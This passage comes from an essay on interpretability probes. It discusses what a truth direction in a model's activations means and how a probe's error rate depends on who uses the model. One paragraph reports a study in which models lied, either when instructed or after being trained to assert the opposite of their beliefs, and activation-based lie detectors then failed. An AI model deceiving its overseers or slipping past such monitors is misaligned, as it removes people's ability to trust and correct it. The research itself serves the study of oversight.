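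*Use and usability* describes two ways to allow for error. One is to appeal to the system's task. If J is supposed to help the model give true answers, then J is wrong when it occurs with a false one, whatever caused it. The other is to count only information in a usable format, such as what a weighted sum of the activations can extract. Even the best weighted sum makes some mistakes, and those may count as misrepresentations even if a more complicated decoder could have recovered the truth. The second way does not depend on purposes, but someone still has to choose the statements used to judge which weighted sum is best.

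### Predicting behaviour and stating a meaning

A bank that wants to flag false answers from its chatbot can test a probe on a sample of its customers' questions. It need not know whether J means "true" or "commonly asserted", because the two will seldom disagree about overdraft fees. If the probe misclassifies 6 per cent of ordinary statements and everything that comes with Victor's string, and a share q of messages contain the string, its overall error rate is

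0.06(1 − q) + q.

The rate is 6 per cent with no such messages and about 7 per cent with one in a hundred. The bank may ignore the difference, unless the messages with the string are the ones that could cost it the most money.

In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed a "pragmatic" way to judge such work: choose test tasks that resemble the final goal and measure progress by success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about the goal only if it rules out internal states that would pass the test but fail later. They also allow that some purposes require less than others. Sorting statements into two classes requires less knowledge of a model's internal structure than editing a single fact in it.

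The restricted sample is enough for the bank as long as its customers keep asking the same sorts of question, but not for someone who wants to catch a model that has learned to hide what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models with instructions or incentives to lie, and found that all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 other models, trained to say the opposite of what they believed, the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82 per cent accuracy, partly because the experimenters had used the same reasoning to check the hidden beliefs. *Did you lie?* concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026)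 likewise tests each probe on kinds of lie absent from its training, but nobody can yet collect a sample of the lies that future models will tell.

If the bank's sample also fixed what J means, the meaning would depend on the bank's customers. Suppose a games studio runs an identical copy of the model, and its players talk to characters such as wizards and flat-earthers. The players' messages often separate what is true from what a character believes, but the bank customers' messages rarely do. J could then mean *what the speaker accepts* at the studio and have no settled content at the bank, even though both copies would respond the same way to any message. If the bank's customers started role-playing, J would acquire a more definite meaning there without any change to the model. The bank does, however, want its forecast of the probe's error rate to depend on its customers.
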